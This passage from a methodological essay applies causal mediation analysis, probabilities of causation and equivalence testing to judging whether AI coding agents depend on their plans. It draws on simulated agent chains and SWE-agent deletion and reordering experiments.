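Neither the NDE nor the NIE shows what happened in the ordinary run. The NIE compares two situations in which the executor lacks the information it had in that run. Even the idle-plan model has an NIE of 1, because withholding the information makes its search fail. This model is in the "either" row with the double-route and fallback models, so all three have the same NDE and NIE for success. A positive NIE is evidence that the plan contains enough information for the repair and that the executor can act on it, but not that the plan governed the ordinary run.

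### Combining two situations

In the term Y(1, M(0)), the executor has the information, but the plan is the one that would have existed if neither model had it. These two situations do not occur together, which is a serious obstacle in medicine. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, a doctor has to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each person both exposures in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

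Researchers usually assume that, given the measured background variables, the mediator's value under one treatment is independent of how the outcome would respond under the other. Statisticians call this a *cross-world* assumption. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that no randomized experiment could reveal both quantities for the same individual, even in principle. Cinelli and colleagues add that randomization cannot enforce the assumption and data cannot falsify it.

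Language models make the problem easier because a plan is text. An experimenter can have an uninformed planner write a plan, save it and give it to an informed executor on the same task. The experimenter still cannot recover the exact plan a particular run would have contained, because a model's output varies between calls, so the experiment uses a random draw from the plans the planner writes in the other condition. Cinelli and colleagues call effects defined by such draws "randomized interventional" versions of the natural effects, and estimating them does not require the cross-world assumption.

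Another approach divides the treatment into components. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes a theory by Robins and colleagues in which these components act through different pathways. In the repair system, one component is the information the planner gets and the other is the information the executor gets. Both normally receive the bug report, but an engineer can easily send it to only one of them. An ordinary randomized experiment then measures the NIE by comparing runs where only the planner gets the report with runs where neither does.

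This works under two conditions. First, the planner's information must affect the result only through the plan, which fails if the planner also leaves notes in a shared folder. Second, the executor's information must not change the plan, which fails if the executor can send questions back to the planner. When one model plans and executes in a single context, the bug report it planned from is still in that context during execution and can affect the result directly. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to start execution in a fresh context containing only the plan.

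### Self-written plans and supplied plans

When a model writes its own plan, the plan and the result both come from that model, which also biases estimates of the plan's effect. Pearl gave an example in 2014 in which T is an educational programme, M is the amount of homework a student does and Y is the exam score. More intelligent students may do a different amount of homework and also score higher for other reasons. Assigning students to the programme at random does not remove this link between homework and scores, so comparing students who did different amounts of homework will give a biased estimate of homework's effect.

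Similarly, runs with good self-written plans may succeed more often than runs with bad ones even if the plans have no effect, and randomizing access to the bug report does not solve this problem. The experimenter has to set the plan, for instance by inserting one from another run, and keep the model's earlier reasoning out of the context.

A plan supplied independently does not fit the original scheme, in which the plan is the mediator. If an engineer writes the plan, it is the same whether or not the executor has the bug report, so M(1) = M(0). The NIE of the information is then zero by definition, even if the executor follows every line of the plan. The plan is now the treatment, and the mediator is what the executor does in response. An experimenter can assign plans at random and estimate their total effect on the result without any cross-world assumption.

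*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes a close medical parallel, in which some patients never fill their prescriptions. Randomizing the prescription shows the effect of prescribing the drug, but the effect of *taking* it is harder to estimate. Robins assumed that the prescription influences the outcome only through the dose received, but without further modelling assumptions he could still derive only upper and lower bounds on the average effect.

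For software repairs, the corresponding assumption is that the plan influences the test results only through the executor's actions. This is quite plausible if the record covers every change to the code, since the tests run on the code, not the plan. It becomes doubtful when a researcher reduces the record to "followed the plan" or "did not follow it". For example, a plan might contain a warning about a misleading file that helps the executor succeed even though it skips the listed steps.

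### Mahale's four-step chain

Estimates can go wrong even when the causal structure is fully known. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, simulated an agent's run as four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The simulation involves no language model, so he could work out the correct answers by hand:

- a₀ is a coin flip with no path to the result.
- a₁ is a coin flip that stands for a retrieval, such as looking up a record.
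- a₂ is another coin flip with no path to the result.
- a₃ is a tool call that copies a₁ with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.
- The result is y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃, with w = 0.5.

The retrieval a₁ corresponds to a supplied plan, and a₃ corresponds to the executor's action. The result y depends directly on a₁ and a₃, with half the weight on each. In the run that Mahale analyses, the steps came out as 0, 1, 1, 1, so y = 1. To test a step, he redraws its value from the same distribution and subtracts the actual result from the average new result.

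He compares two versions of the total effect. For the *marginal* effect, all later steps run again with fresh randomness. For the effect under *common random numbers*, they run again with the original random draws, so they change only if an earlier step has changed. The direct effect holds all later actions at their original values.

| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect |
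|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| a₂, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On the marginal measure, the inert first step scores the same as the decisive retrieval. The first step, a₀, influences nothing, but redrawing it restarts the run from that point, so the retrieval is redrawn too. The retrieval succeeded in the original run but succeeds only half the time when redrawn, so the average result drops from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are identical on every possible run of the chain, so choosing a different run or a stricter threshold would not separate the two steps.

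A researcher could make the same mistake with plans by taking one successful run, deleting a line of the plan, rerunning the executor several times and attributing every failure to the deletion. Some of those failures would have happened with the plan intact. In Mahale's chain, one remedy is to set a step to each of its two values and average many fresh runs separately for each value. The average result is 0.95 with a₁ set to 1 and 0.05 with a₁ set to 0, a difference of 0.90, whereas setting a₀ to 1 or 0 makes no difference. Experiments that compare two specified plans over repeated runs already use this design.

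Common random numbers also remove the false effect, but they are hard to use with a language model. Changing the plan changes the model's probabilities for the next word, so the same random draw may select a different word. Mahale simulated a choice among 32 words in which about 18% of the probability had moved. Reusing the draw gave the same word 41% of the time, while the best possible method would do so 82% of the time. Replaying a run exactly is difficult even with an unchanged prompt. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt yielded 80 different texts at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words.

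The direct effect also has a weakness, because measuring it can force unlikely behaviour. Holding a₃ at 1 after changing a₁ to 0 makes the tool call contradict the retrieval, which it would otherwise do only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the forced behaviour was, separately for the runs where the step changed. Giving an uninformed planner's plan to an informed executor may create a similarly unusual situation. If the executor behaves oddly because the plan conflicts with the bug report, the estimated NDE will include that reaction.

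### Effects that cancel

Under common random numbers, inert steps always score exactly zero, but a step that isn't inert can also score zero. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval result. Replaying such a run with the same random draw reverses it again, so a₃ is 0 when a₁ is 1, and 1 when a₁ is 0. With equal weights, y is therefore 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. On those runs, the decisive step has a total effect of exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.

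Mahale checked this in simulation, where reversals occurred in 9.7% of 20,000 runs. He ran his estimator on 300 runs, 18 of which contained a reversal, and it returned zero for the decisive step in all 18.

The exact zero depends on the equal weights and disappeared at each of the five other values of w that he tried. Partial cancellation does not require equal weights. With w = 0.4, changing the retrieval from 0 to 1 on a reversed run lowers y by 0.2, while the direct route alone would raise it by 0.4. A researcher running a small experiment could easily mistake the remaining effect for no effect. Averaging over many runs helps in Mahale's chain because reversals are rare, but it would not help if the tool call always did the opposite of what the retrieval suggested.

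Plans can have opposing effects on different tasks, rescuing some repairs and spoiling others, but in Mahale's chain the opposing effects occur within a single run. In Pearl's similar medical example, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of clots. The pill's total effect could therefore be small even if its direct effect is harmful. Similarly, an agent's plan might point to the correct edit but also trigger a later check that rejects that edit.

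The plan's "share" of the total effect is also misleading when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale changed the sign of the tool call's contribution and set w to 0.2. Redrawing the retrieval then had a total effect of +0.30, with a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40. The mediated share is 4/3, higher than the score of 1 for a step that acts *only* through later steps. He therefore leaves the share undefined in such cases and reports how many he excluded, rather than rounding it down to 1. Pearl's ratios need the same caution because 1 − NDE/TE also exceeds 1 when the direct and total effects have opposite signs.

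### Steps that never vary

Resampling a step can also show zero effect because the new draws are identical to the original. If q = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it after the same retrieval gives the same action every time. All its measured effects are then exactly zero, however much of the result depends on it. Mahale guards against this by reporting the *change rate*, the proportion of redraws that differ from the original. In his simulation, it was 0 for the tool call and about 0.5 for the retrieval. When the change rate is zero, the experiment never tested a different action, so a zero effect is not evidence that the step was unimportant.

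A model asked repeatedly to plan a routine repair may well name the same file and edit each time. The results will then match because the executor received the same instructions. Rewording the plan does not change this, so the change rate should count differences in the actions the plan specifies. If the planner never produces a different instruction on its own, the experimenter has to write one.

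## What equal success rates can and cannot show

More runs would show whether the drop in the software-repair example, from 92% success with the plans to 90% without them, is real. We still would not know how many of the successful runs needed the plan, or in how many it contributed to the success.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities in 1999, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) showed how closely data can determine them. For a plan, the *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that a run which succeeded with the plan would have failed without it. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that a run which failed without the plan would have succeeded with it.

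Let p₁ be the success rate with the plan and p₀ the rate without it, and suppose the experimenter assigns runs to the two conditions at random. Tian and Pearl proved the following bounds:

- PN lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.
- PS lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

With rates of 0.92 and 0.90, PN is between about 0.02 and 0.11, and PS is between 0.2 and 1. The table shows where these limits come from by dividing 100 repairs in the two most extreme ways that fit both rates.

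| Outcome of the repair | Fewest rescued by the plan | Most rescued by the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only with the plan | 2 | 10 |
| Succeeds either way | 90 | 82 |
| Succeeds only without the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Fails either way | 8 | 0 |

In both columns, 92 repairs succeed with the plan and 90 succeed without it. In the left column, the plan is necessary for 2 of the 92 successes, and adding it would turn 2 of the 10 failures without it into successes. In the right column, the plan is necessary for 10 of the 92 successes, and adding it would turn all 10 failures into successes.

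The deletion test therefore limits necessity quite tightly but provides very little evidence about sufficiency. PS also covers only the ten tasks on which the executor's own route fails, so it does not measure whether the plan could have produced the other 90 repairs if that route had been unavailable.

The lower bounds become exact if the plan never turns a success into a failure, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*. PN is then 0.022 and PS is 0.2. Epidemiologists commonly assume that a harmful exposure never prevents disease. The same kind of assumption is riskier for plans, because a mistaken plan can make the executor fail at a repair it would otherwise have completed.

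In lawsuits over harmful exposures, courts have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. If it did, and there is no confounding, PN is above one half. No plan could pass this test here, because doubling a 90% success rate would exceed 100%.

### Why more runs do not narrow the bounds

The bounds already treat the two rates as known exactly. The missing information is whether the runs that succeed with the plan are the ones that would have succeeded without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives related bounds on how often a monitor detects behaviour that a change to the prompt caused, and notes that the interval can stay wide even with unlimited samples.

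An experimenter can at least run the same task with and without the plan. If repeated runs under the same condition always had the same outcome, one pair of runs per task would place each task in one of the table's four rows and determine PN and PS. But real executors vary between runs. Suppose every task has a 92% chance of success with the plan and a 90% chance without it. If runs are independent, a run with the plan and a run without it will have different outcomes on about 16% of tasks, but two runs with the plan will also differ on about 15%. A changed outcome on a single task is therefore weak evidence that the plan mattered.

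Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give another reason not to classify individual runs this way. Two runs can produce identical text when the prompt contains a piece of information, then diverge when the experimenter removes it and reuses each run's random seed. If only one answer changes, the test implies that the information influenced only that run, even though the original texts were the same.

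Repeating each task many times helps because it gives a separate success rate for each task. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed that measuring such background differences narrows the bounds. Suppose half of the 100 repairs involve unfamiliar code, where the plans raise the number of successes from 42 to 50 out of 50. The other half involve familiar code, where the plans reduce it from 48 to 42. The totals are still 90 without the plans and 92 with them, but the plans were necessary for at least eight repairs, so PN is at least 0.087 instead of 0.022. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of the causal structure can also tighten the bounds.

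Another approach is to replay the randomness of the original run with a changed input. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) do this by representing the random choice of each word as explicit noise. Their noise model keeps the original word unless the change makes some alternative more likely relative to it. This is a reasonable convention, but other noise models would give the same word probabilities but different counterfactual texts.

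Records of ordinary use can sometimes supply the missing information. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 people die when researchers assign them a drug, and 14 of 1,000 die when researchers withhold it. From these rates alone, PN could be as low as 0.125. When people choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The 28 deaths among non-users equal 14 per 1,000 people across both groups, which accounts for all the deaths expected if nobody took the drug. So none of the users would have died without it, and PN for the users who died is exactly 1. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that decides for itself whether to open its plan file, if its ordinary logs are available alongside an experiment that controls access to the file.

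### Excess and etiologic fractions

PN counts only successes that would otherwise have been failures. In epidemiology, the corresponding share of disease cases is called the *excess fraction*. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes it from the *etiologic fraction*, the share of cases that an exposure helped to cause, including those that would have occurred without it.

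Greenland and Robins illustrated the difference between the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction with former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of the soldiers develop leukemia, and 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, in which case both fractions are 6/24, or 0.25. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years, six of which would otherwise have fallen after the 20-year limit. The excess fraction is then still 0.25, but the etiologic fraction is 1 because the radiation contributed to every case. A perfect comparison group would show 18 expected cases in both scenarios, and Greenland and Robins point out that studying more people would not settle which scenario is true.

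The etiologic fraction can be 1 even when the excess fraction is zero. As far as anyone knows, rabies killed everyone born in 1860 who developed its overt form, so its etiologic fraction for their deaths is 1. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

The same applies to plans. Suppose the plans never spoil a repair. If one executor follows every plan and has a fallback that works 90% of the time, the plans helped produce all 92 successes but were necessary for only two. If another executor uses a plan only when its own search has failed, the plans helped with only those two. The excess fraction is about 2% for both executors, but the etiologic fraction is 100% for the first and about 2% for the second. Since the excess fraction cannot exceed the etiologic fraction, researchers can still use it as a lower bound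 on influence, as Bürger and colleagues do in a diagnosis experiment.

Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model follows a correct hint in 80% of runs and would find the answer without the hint in 25% of runs, with the two being independent. The hint is then used in 80% of runs but necessary in only 60%, because in the other 20% the model would have been right anyway. If the model could find the answer unaided in 90% of runs, it would still follow the hint just as often, but the hint would be necessary in only 8% of runs.

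Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that such redundancy can make a real cause of disease appear to have no effect, and that redundancy is more common when the alternative routes share requirements. In their example, an exposure causes disease in combination with one other factor, while a separate route needs two factors. If each of the three factors is present in 40% of people and they occur independently, 6.4% of exposed people complete both routes. If the routes share a factor, so that only two are needed in all, 16% do. An executor's routes with and without a plan both require access to the code and the skill to edit it, so an executor that can carry out a plan will often be able to complete the task without one.

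When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example as years of life lost. An experimenter can count how many actions the executor takes before the tests pass. The limit on actions also affects the excess fraction. If a coding agent can keep trying almost indefinitely, it may eventually complete nearly every repair without the plan, which would bring the excess fraction close to zero. Under a tight limit, deleting the plan could have a large effect on the same executor. Action counts can still miss a plan's influence, because a plan can guide the work without saving any steps.

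Tian and Pearl described PN and PS as too crude for causes that act in several stages. *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) divides the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient among the paths through which it acts. But the parts add up to that probability, which is at most 0.10 in the repair example, so the decomposition leaves out every success the executor would have reached anyway.

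### Small samples and equivalence tests

Sampling error is a separate problem, and more runs do reduce it. Suppose 500 runs in each condition give 460 successes with the plan and 450 without it. The 95% interval for the drop is about −1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. It includes zero, so a standard test finds no significant difference, but it also includes a drop of five points. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

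A test's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. If the true drop is two points, an experiment with 500 runs per condition has a power of only about 20%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,200 runs per condition. As a rule of thumb, the smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this smallest detectable effect for each of its null results. In the repair example, it is about five points, which is half the largest possible gain because a 90% success rate can rise by at most ten points.

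*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that standard tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that it is too small to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop at least that large and the other to rule out a gain at least that large. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the two conditions as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

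For the 500 runs per condition, the 90% interval for the drop is −0.98 to 4.98 points. This lies just inside a five-point margin, so the data establish equivalence within five points, but they are inconclusive for a margin of three. With 10,000 runs per condition and the same success rates, the 95% interval would be about 1.2 to 2.8 points, so the drop would be both significantly different from zero and equivalent to zero within three points.

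Running the same tasks in both conditions can make a test more precise. The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the two outcomes differ. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals. In the median comparison, the outcomes differed on 12% of test questions. Singh calculates that, at this rate, establishing equivalence within two percentage points takes 1,855 questions. Lakens's formula, which accounts for having to pass both one-sided tests, gives about 2,570. Halving the margin quadruples either number.

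In Singh's data, the two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right, and the differences cancelled out in the overall score.

Sharing randomness between runs can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models reliably, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found.

### Choosing the margin

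Lakens recommends setting the margin before collecting data. If neither theory nor practical considerations suggest one, he proposes using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. This is workable, but it lets researchers with fewer resources treat larger differences as negligible.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had a more substantive reason for its five-point margin. It compared eight models with scores near the maximum, and the next group of models was 30 to 48 points behind. It also tried margins of three and seven points.

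A margin of five percentage points would be far too wide for the repair example, because a plan could prevent almost half of the executor's failures and still count as making no difference. A margin of one point, or a tenth of those failures, would be easier to defend. But if both true success rates were 90%, an experiment with independent runs would need about 15,400 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within one point.

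Some researchers avoid choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to be statistically significant, so it reported the tightest margin that its data supported. For the 500 runs per condition, the tightest margin is about five points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that a margin derived from the data only rules out larger effects. Such a margin does not establish equivalence, because nobody decided in advance that smaller effects were unimportant.

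Passing an equivalence test on success rates would still not show that the executor ignored the plan, because its fallback may be equally good.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A *ceiling effect* occurs when scores are so high that they have little room to improve. The table shows the Tian-Pearl bounds when the success rates with and without the plan are exactly equal.

| Success rate in both conditions | Possible PN | Possible PS |
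|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| 90% | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 1 |
| 50% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.11 |

Equal success rates near 100% show that the plan was rarely necessary, but not whether it was sufficient. Equal rates near zero show that the plan was rarely enough to make a failing run succeed. The plan may have been poor, or the executor may not have used it or may have lacked the skill or tools to carry it out.

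The high values of PN in the lower rows are possible only if the plans cause as many failures as they prevent. If plans never cause a failure, equal success rates make both PN and PS zero at every level, although the executor may still have used the plan in every successful run.

### Weighing "ignored" against "used, with a fallback"

Unaided success also limits how well a null effect can distinguish an executor that ignored its plans from one that used them. Suppose an experimenter picks some tasks that the executor completed with a plan, deletes the plans and reruns the tasks. If the executor had ignored the plans, it succeeded without their help, and we assume it is certain to do so again. If it had used them, it can still succeed without them on a proportion r of such tasks. The probability of n independent successes is therefore 1 if the plans were ignored and rⁿ if they were used, which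 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1/rⁿ in favour of "ignored".

Twenty unchanged results with r = 0.95 favour "ignored" by only about 2.8 to 1, because a good fallback would produce the same twenty successes 36% of the time. Three unchanged results with r = 0.30 favour it by about 37 to 1. The next table shows how many unchanged results are needed for a ratio of at least 20 to 1.

| Fallback's success rate r | Unchanged results needed |
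|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 3 |

The experimenter has to combine the ratio with what they believed beforehand. If "used" initially seemed four times as likely as "ignored", the twenty easy tasks would leave "used" ahead by about 1.4 to 1, while the three hard tasks would put "ignored" ahead by about 9 to 1.

These figures assume, among other things, that the tasks are independent. If the three hard repairs all involve the same file, a fallback that finds it once will probably find it each time. The three results then provide little more evidence than one would, and the ratio could be as low as 3.3 to 1.

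The calculation also treats r as known. Suppose the experimenter thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average is still 0.30, but the average probability of three successes is 0.063 rather than 0.027, and the ratio falls from 37 to about 16. Uncertainty about r always weakens the evidence for "ignored", because the higher values of r make a run of successes much more likely.

The least realistic assumption, especially on hard tasks, is that an executor that ignores the plan is certain to succeed again. If it succeeds again with probability s, each success after deletion favours "ignored" by a factor of only s/r. With s = 0.5 and r = 0.30, three successes give a ratio of 4.6 to 1. If s equals r, they give no evidence. A failure after deletion would rule out "ignored" if s were 1, but with s = 0.5 and r = 0.30 it favours "used" by just 1.4 to 1. The experimenter can estimate s by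 rerunning the same tasks with the plans intact, since an executor that ignores its plans should do equally well with and without them.

The ratio also depends on how the experimenter selected the tasks. The figure of 37 to 1 takes the original successes as given, which is appropriate if the experimenter picked three past successes without considering how many other tasks had failed. If the experimenter chose the three tasks before running them, the original successes are also evidence. An executor that ignored its plans and could solve 30% of such tasks would have completed all three only 2.7% of the time, while one following reliable plans would always have completed them. This evidence exactly cancels the 37 to 1 ratio, so the combined results favor neither explanation.

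Even when the ratio is valid, it compares "ignored" only with "used, with a fallback". Three successes on hard tasks support the idle-plan and double-route models as strongly as they support "ignored".

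## Experiments that remove, replace or reorder the plan

Liu and colleagues ran the deletion test on coding agents in a study of 21,120 runs. The agents repaired real bugs reported on GitHub using SWE-agent, software that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised for coding. Most runs used 497 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the rest used 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

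SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The plan is the same for every issue and doesn't specify a file or a fix, so deleting it removes a procedure but no facts about the bug. The researchers compared this plan with no plan and with six variations. Two left out reproduction or validation, one added runs of the project's existing tests, and one added a summary of the changes at the end. Another moved patching ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

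A program assigned each action to a phase and then scored every run on three scales, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that occurred at least once.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity** falls when the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan.

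Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the scores for coverage, order and fidelity. For example, an agent that navigates and patches but writes no tests scores 0.5 on coverage, 0.5 on order and 1 on fidelity, so its overall compliance is 0.63.

### A plan that duplicates a habit

All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan, though the size of the drop varied. Each model also resolved some issues without the plan that it failed to resolve with it.

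| Model | Usual phases with no plan | Loss without the plan | Issues resolved only without the plan | Of these, left after checking repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | all four | small | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | often all but reproduction | small | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | navigate and patch | substantial | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | navigate and patch | largest | 11 | 7 |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little without the plan because they still worked in much the same way. Most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four phases in the standard order, with some other work in between. For these models the plan largely duplicates a habit from training, so deleting it cannot show whether the plan or the habit guided the original runs.

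The reordered plan is more informative because it conflicts with Devstral-small's usual order of work. Given this plan, the model still reproduced bugs before patching them. Its successful runs had an average order score of 0.75, exactly what an agent would score by completing all four phases in the old sequence. When the researchers repeated the standard plan every five steps, the order score was 0.99. The order in the plan therefore seems to contribute little to Devstral-small's near-perfect adherence to the standard order.

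DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching when the reordered plan put patching right after navigation. But it also tended to do this with no plan, so this is weak evidence that it was following the reordered one. It resolved 191 issues with the standard plan and 196 with the reordered plan. On the issues where repeated runs gave consistent results, the resolution rates were 38.3% and 38%, respectively.

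### Poor compliance and a large loss

DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet removing the plan hurt it most. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models took fewer distinct actions and usually skipped reproduction or validation. The plan had evidently changed their work even though they followed it only in part. An overseer looking only at compliance scores might wrongly conclude that the plan was irrelevant.

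A formatting fault makes the evidence from DeepSeek-R1 less clear. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format on 349 issues, and repeated errors ended those runs. Adding the summary phase led to the same fault on 413 issues (83%). A request to summarise the changes at the end cannot have made the bugs harder to fix, so it seems that small changes to the prompt could disrupt the model's formatting. The same fault may explain some of the model's drop in performance when it had no plan.

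Software that accepts tool calls in either format would be a better remedy than excluding the runs with malformed calls. Exclusion would not solve the problem, because the remaining issues might be easier. DeepSeek-V3 provides cleaner evidence that a model can depend on a plan without following it closely, since it also complied poorly and its performance fell substantially, and the researchers describe no such fault in its runs.

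Early termination also distorts the compliance scores. When the validation phase was removed, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs averaged 0.20 on coverage but a perfect 1.00 on fidelity, because an agent that stops early has little chance to do anything outside the plan.

### Removing a step that the agent usually skips

GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase even when the plan included it, but removing that phase from the plan still notably lowered the model's success rate. This may be because the model skipped reproduction mainly on easier problems, where the bug report was enough to locate the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones, where reproduction was needed.

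Another reason is that a shortened plan can stop a model from doing something it would otherwise do by habit. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The models apparently treated the shorter list as complete, which would explain why Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Deleting one step from a plan therefore does not isolate that step's contribution, because the deletion also changes what the remaining steps imply.

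The value of a step also depends on the tasks. Every SWE-bench issue needs a patch, so reproducing the bug never shows that no fix is needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested agents on 200 tasks that required no code changes, such as reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents proposed undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the issue first partly corrected this, but it also led them to leave partially fixed issues alone when they still needed a patch. An experiment on SWE-bench would not detect either effect.

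### Chance variation between runs

Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on each issue. For GPT-5 mini, the outcome varied on 96 of the 497 issues, so any two of these runs differed on 64 issues on average. Deleting the plan changed the outcome on at least 69 issues. The model solved 34 that it had failed with the plan, and because its total fell, it must have failed at least 35 that it had solved. That minimum of 69 is only slightly more than the 64 that differed between runs of the same plan.

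The researchers also found statistically significant differences between runs with the same plan, using McNemar's test to check whether one run resolved more issues than the other. Identical settings therefore seem to have produced totals that differed by more than chance would explain. Unless the cause is known, it is hard to attribute the small losses of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini to the missing plan.

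To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated their comparisons on issues that had the same outcome in all three standard runs. This check is sensible, but each altered plan apparently ran only once per issue. The total of 21,120 runs equals ten for each model on each of the 528 issues, with one run for each of the eight settings plus two repeats of the standard plan. If a model resolves an issue 20% of the time whatever the plan, it has about a 10% chance of failing all three standard runs and then succeeding in the single run without a plan. Some issues may therefore appear in the table's last column by chance.

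Selecting issues with stable outcomes also favours those that a model nearly always or nearly never resolves, where a plan can make the least difference. Faulty benchmark problems may have a similar effect, because if a test rejects correct patches, the agent fails with or without a plan. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%.

### Problems the model may have seen before

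A model that saw an issue's fix during training may need neither a plan nor a search. Liu and colleagues inspected the issues that models resolved only without the plan. With the plan, the models had written faulty reproduction tests, then repeatedly patched the code and failed. Without it, they skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. The record of their actions would look the same whether the plan had hindered them by requiring a difficult step or they had remembered the patch from training.

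SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce this problem by using projects whose licences make their code less likely to appear in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on this benchmark on average. The models resolved so few of the 266 Python issues that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. This selection biases any comparison of success rates. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would not recur in another run, so the standard plan would look better than the alternatives even if it had no effect.

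### Replacing the text instead of deleting it

Replacement changes only the content of the text in the plan's position. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) used it on a "preplan", a short analysis that a model writes before planning how to solve a mathematics problem. The preplan identifies the type of problem, useful concepts and likely pitfalls, but contains no calculations. Wang and Zhang trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write a preplan, then a plan, then a solution. Part of the training reward depended on how closely the plan matched the preplan.

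During testing, the experiment replaced the model's preplan with another text and let the model write the plan and solution freely. The table shows the percentage of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark for which the most common answer in 16 attempts was correct.

| Preplan supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
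| Its own, with sentences shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| A content-free placeholder | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| One from a different problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

Replacing the preplan with the placeholder lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate by only three percentage points. By the bounds on necessity, at most about 6% of its successes required its own preplan instead of the placeholder. But a preplan from a different problem lowered the rate by more than 50 points. The model therefore does use the preplan, and the content can determine whether it succeeds, which the placeholder result alone would not show. The model hardly needs its own preplan because it still has the problem and can redo the analysis while writing the plan.

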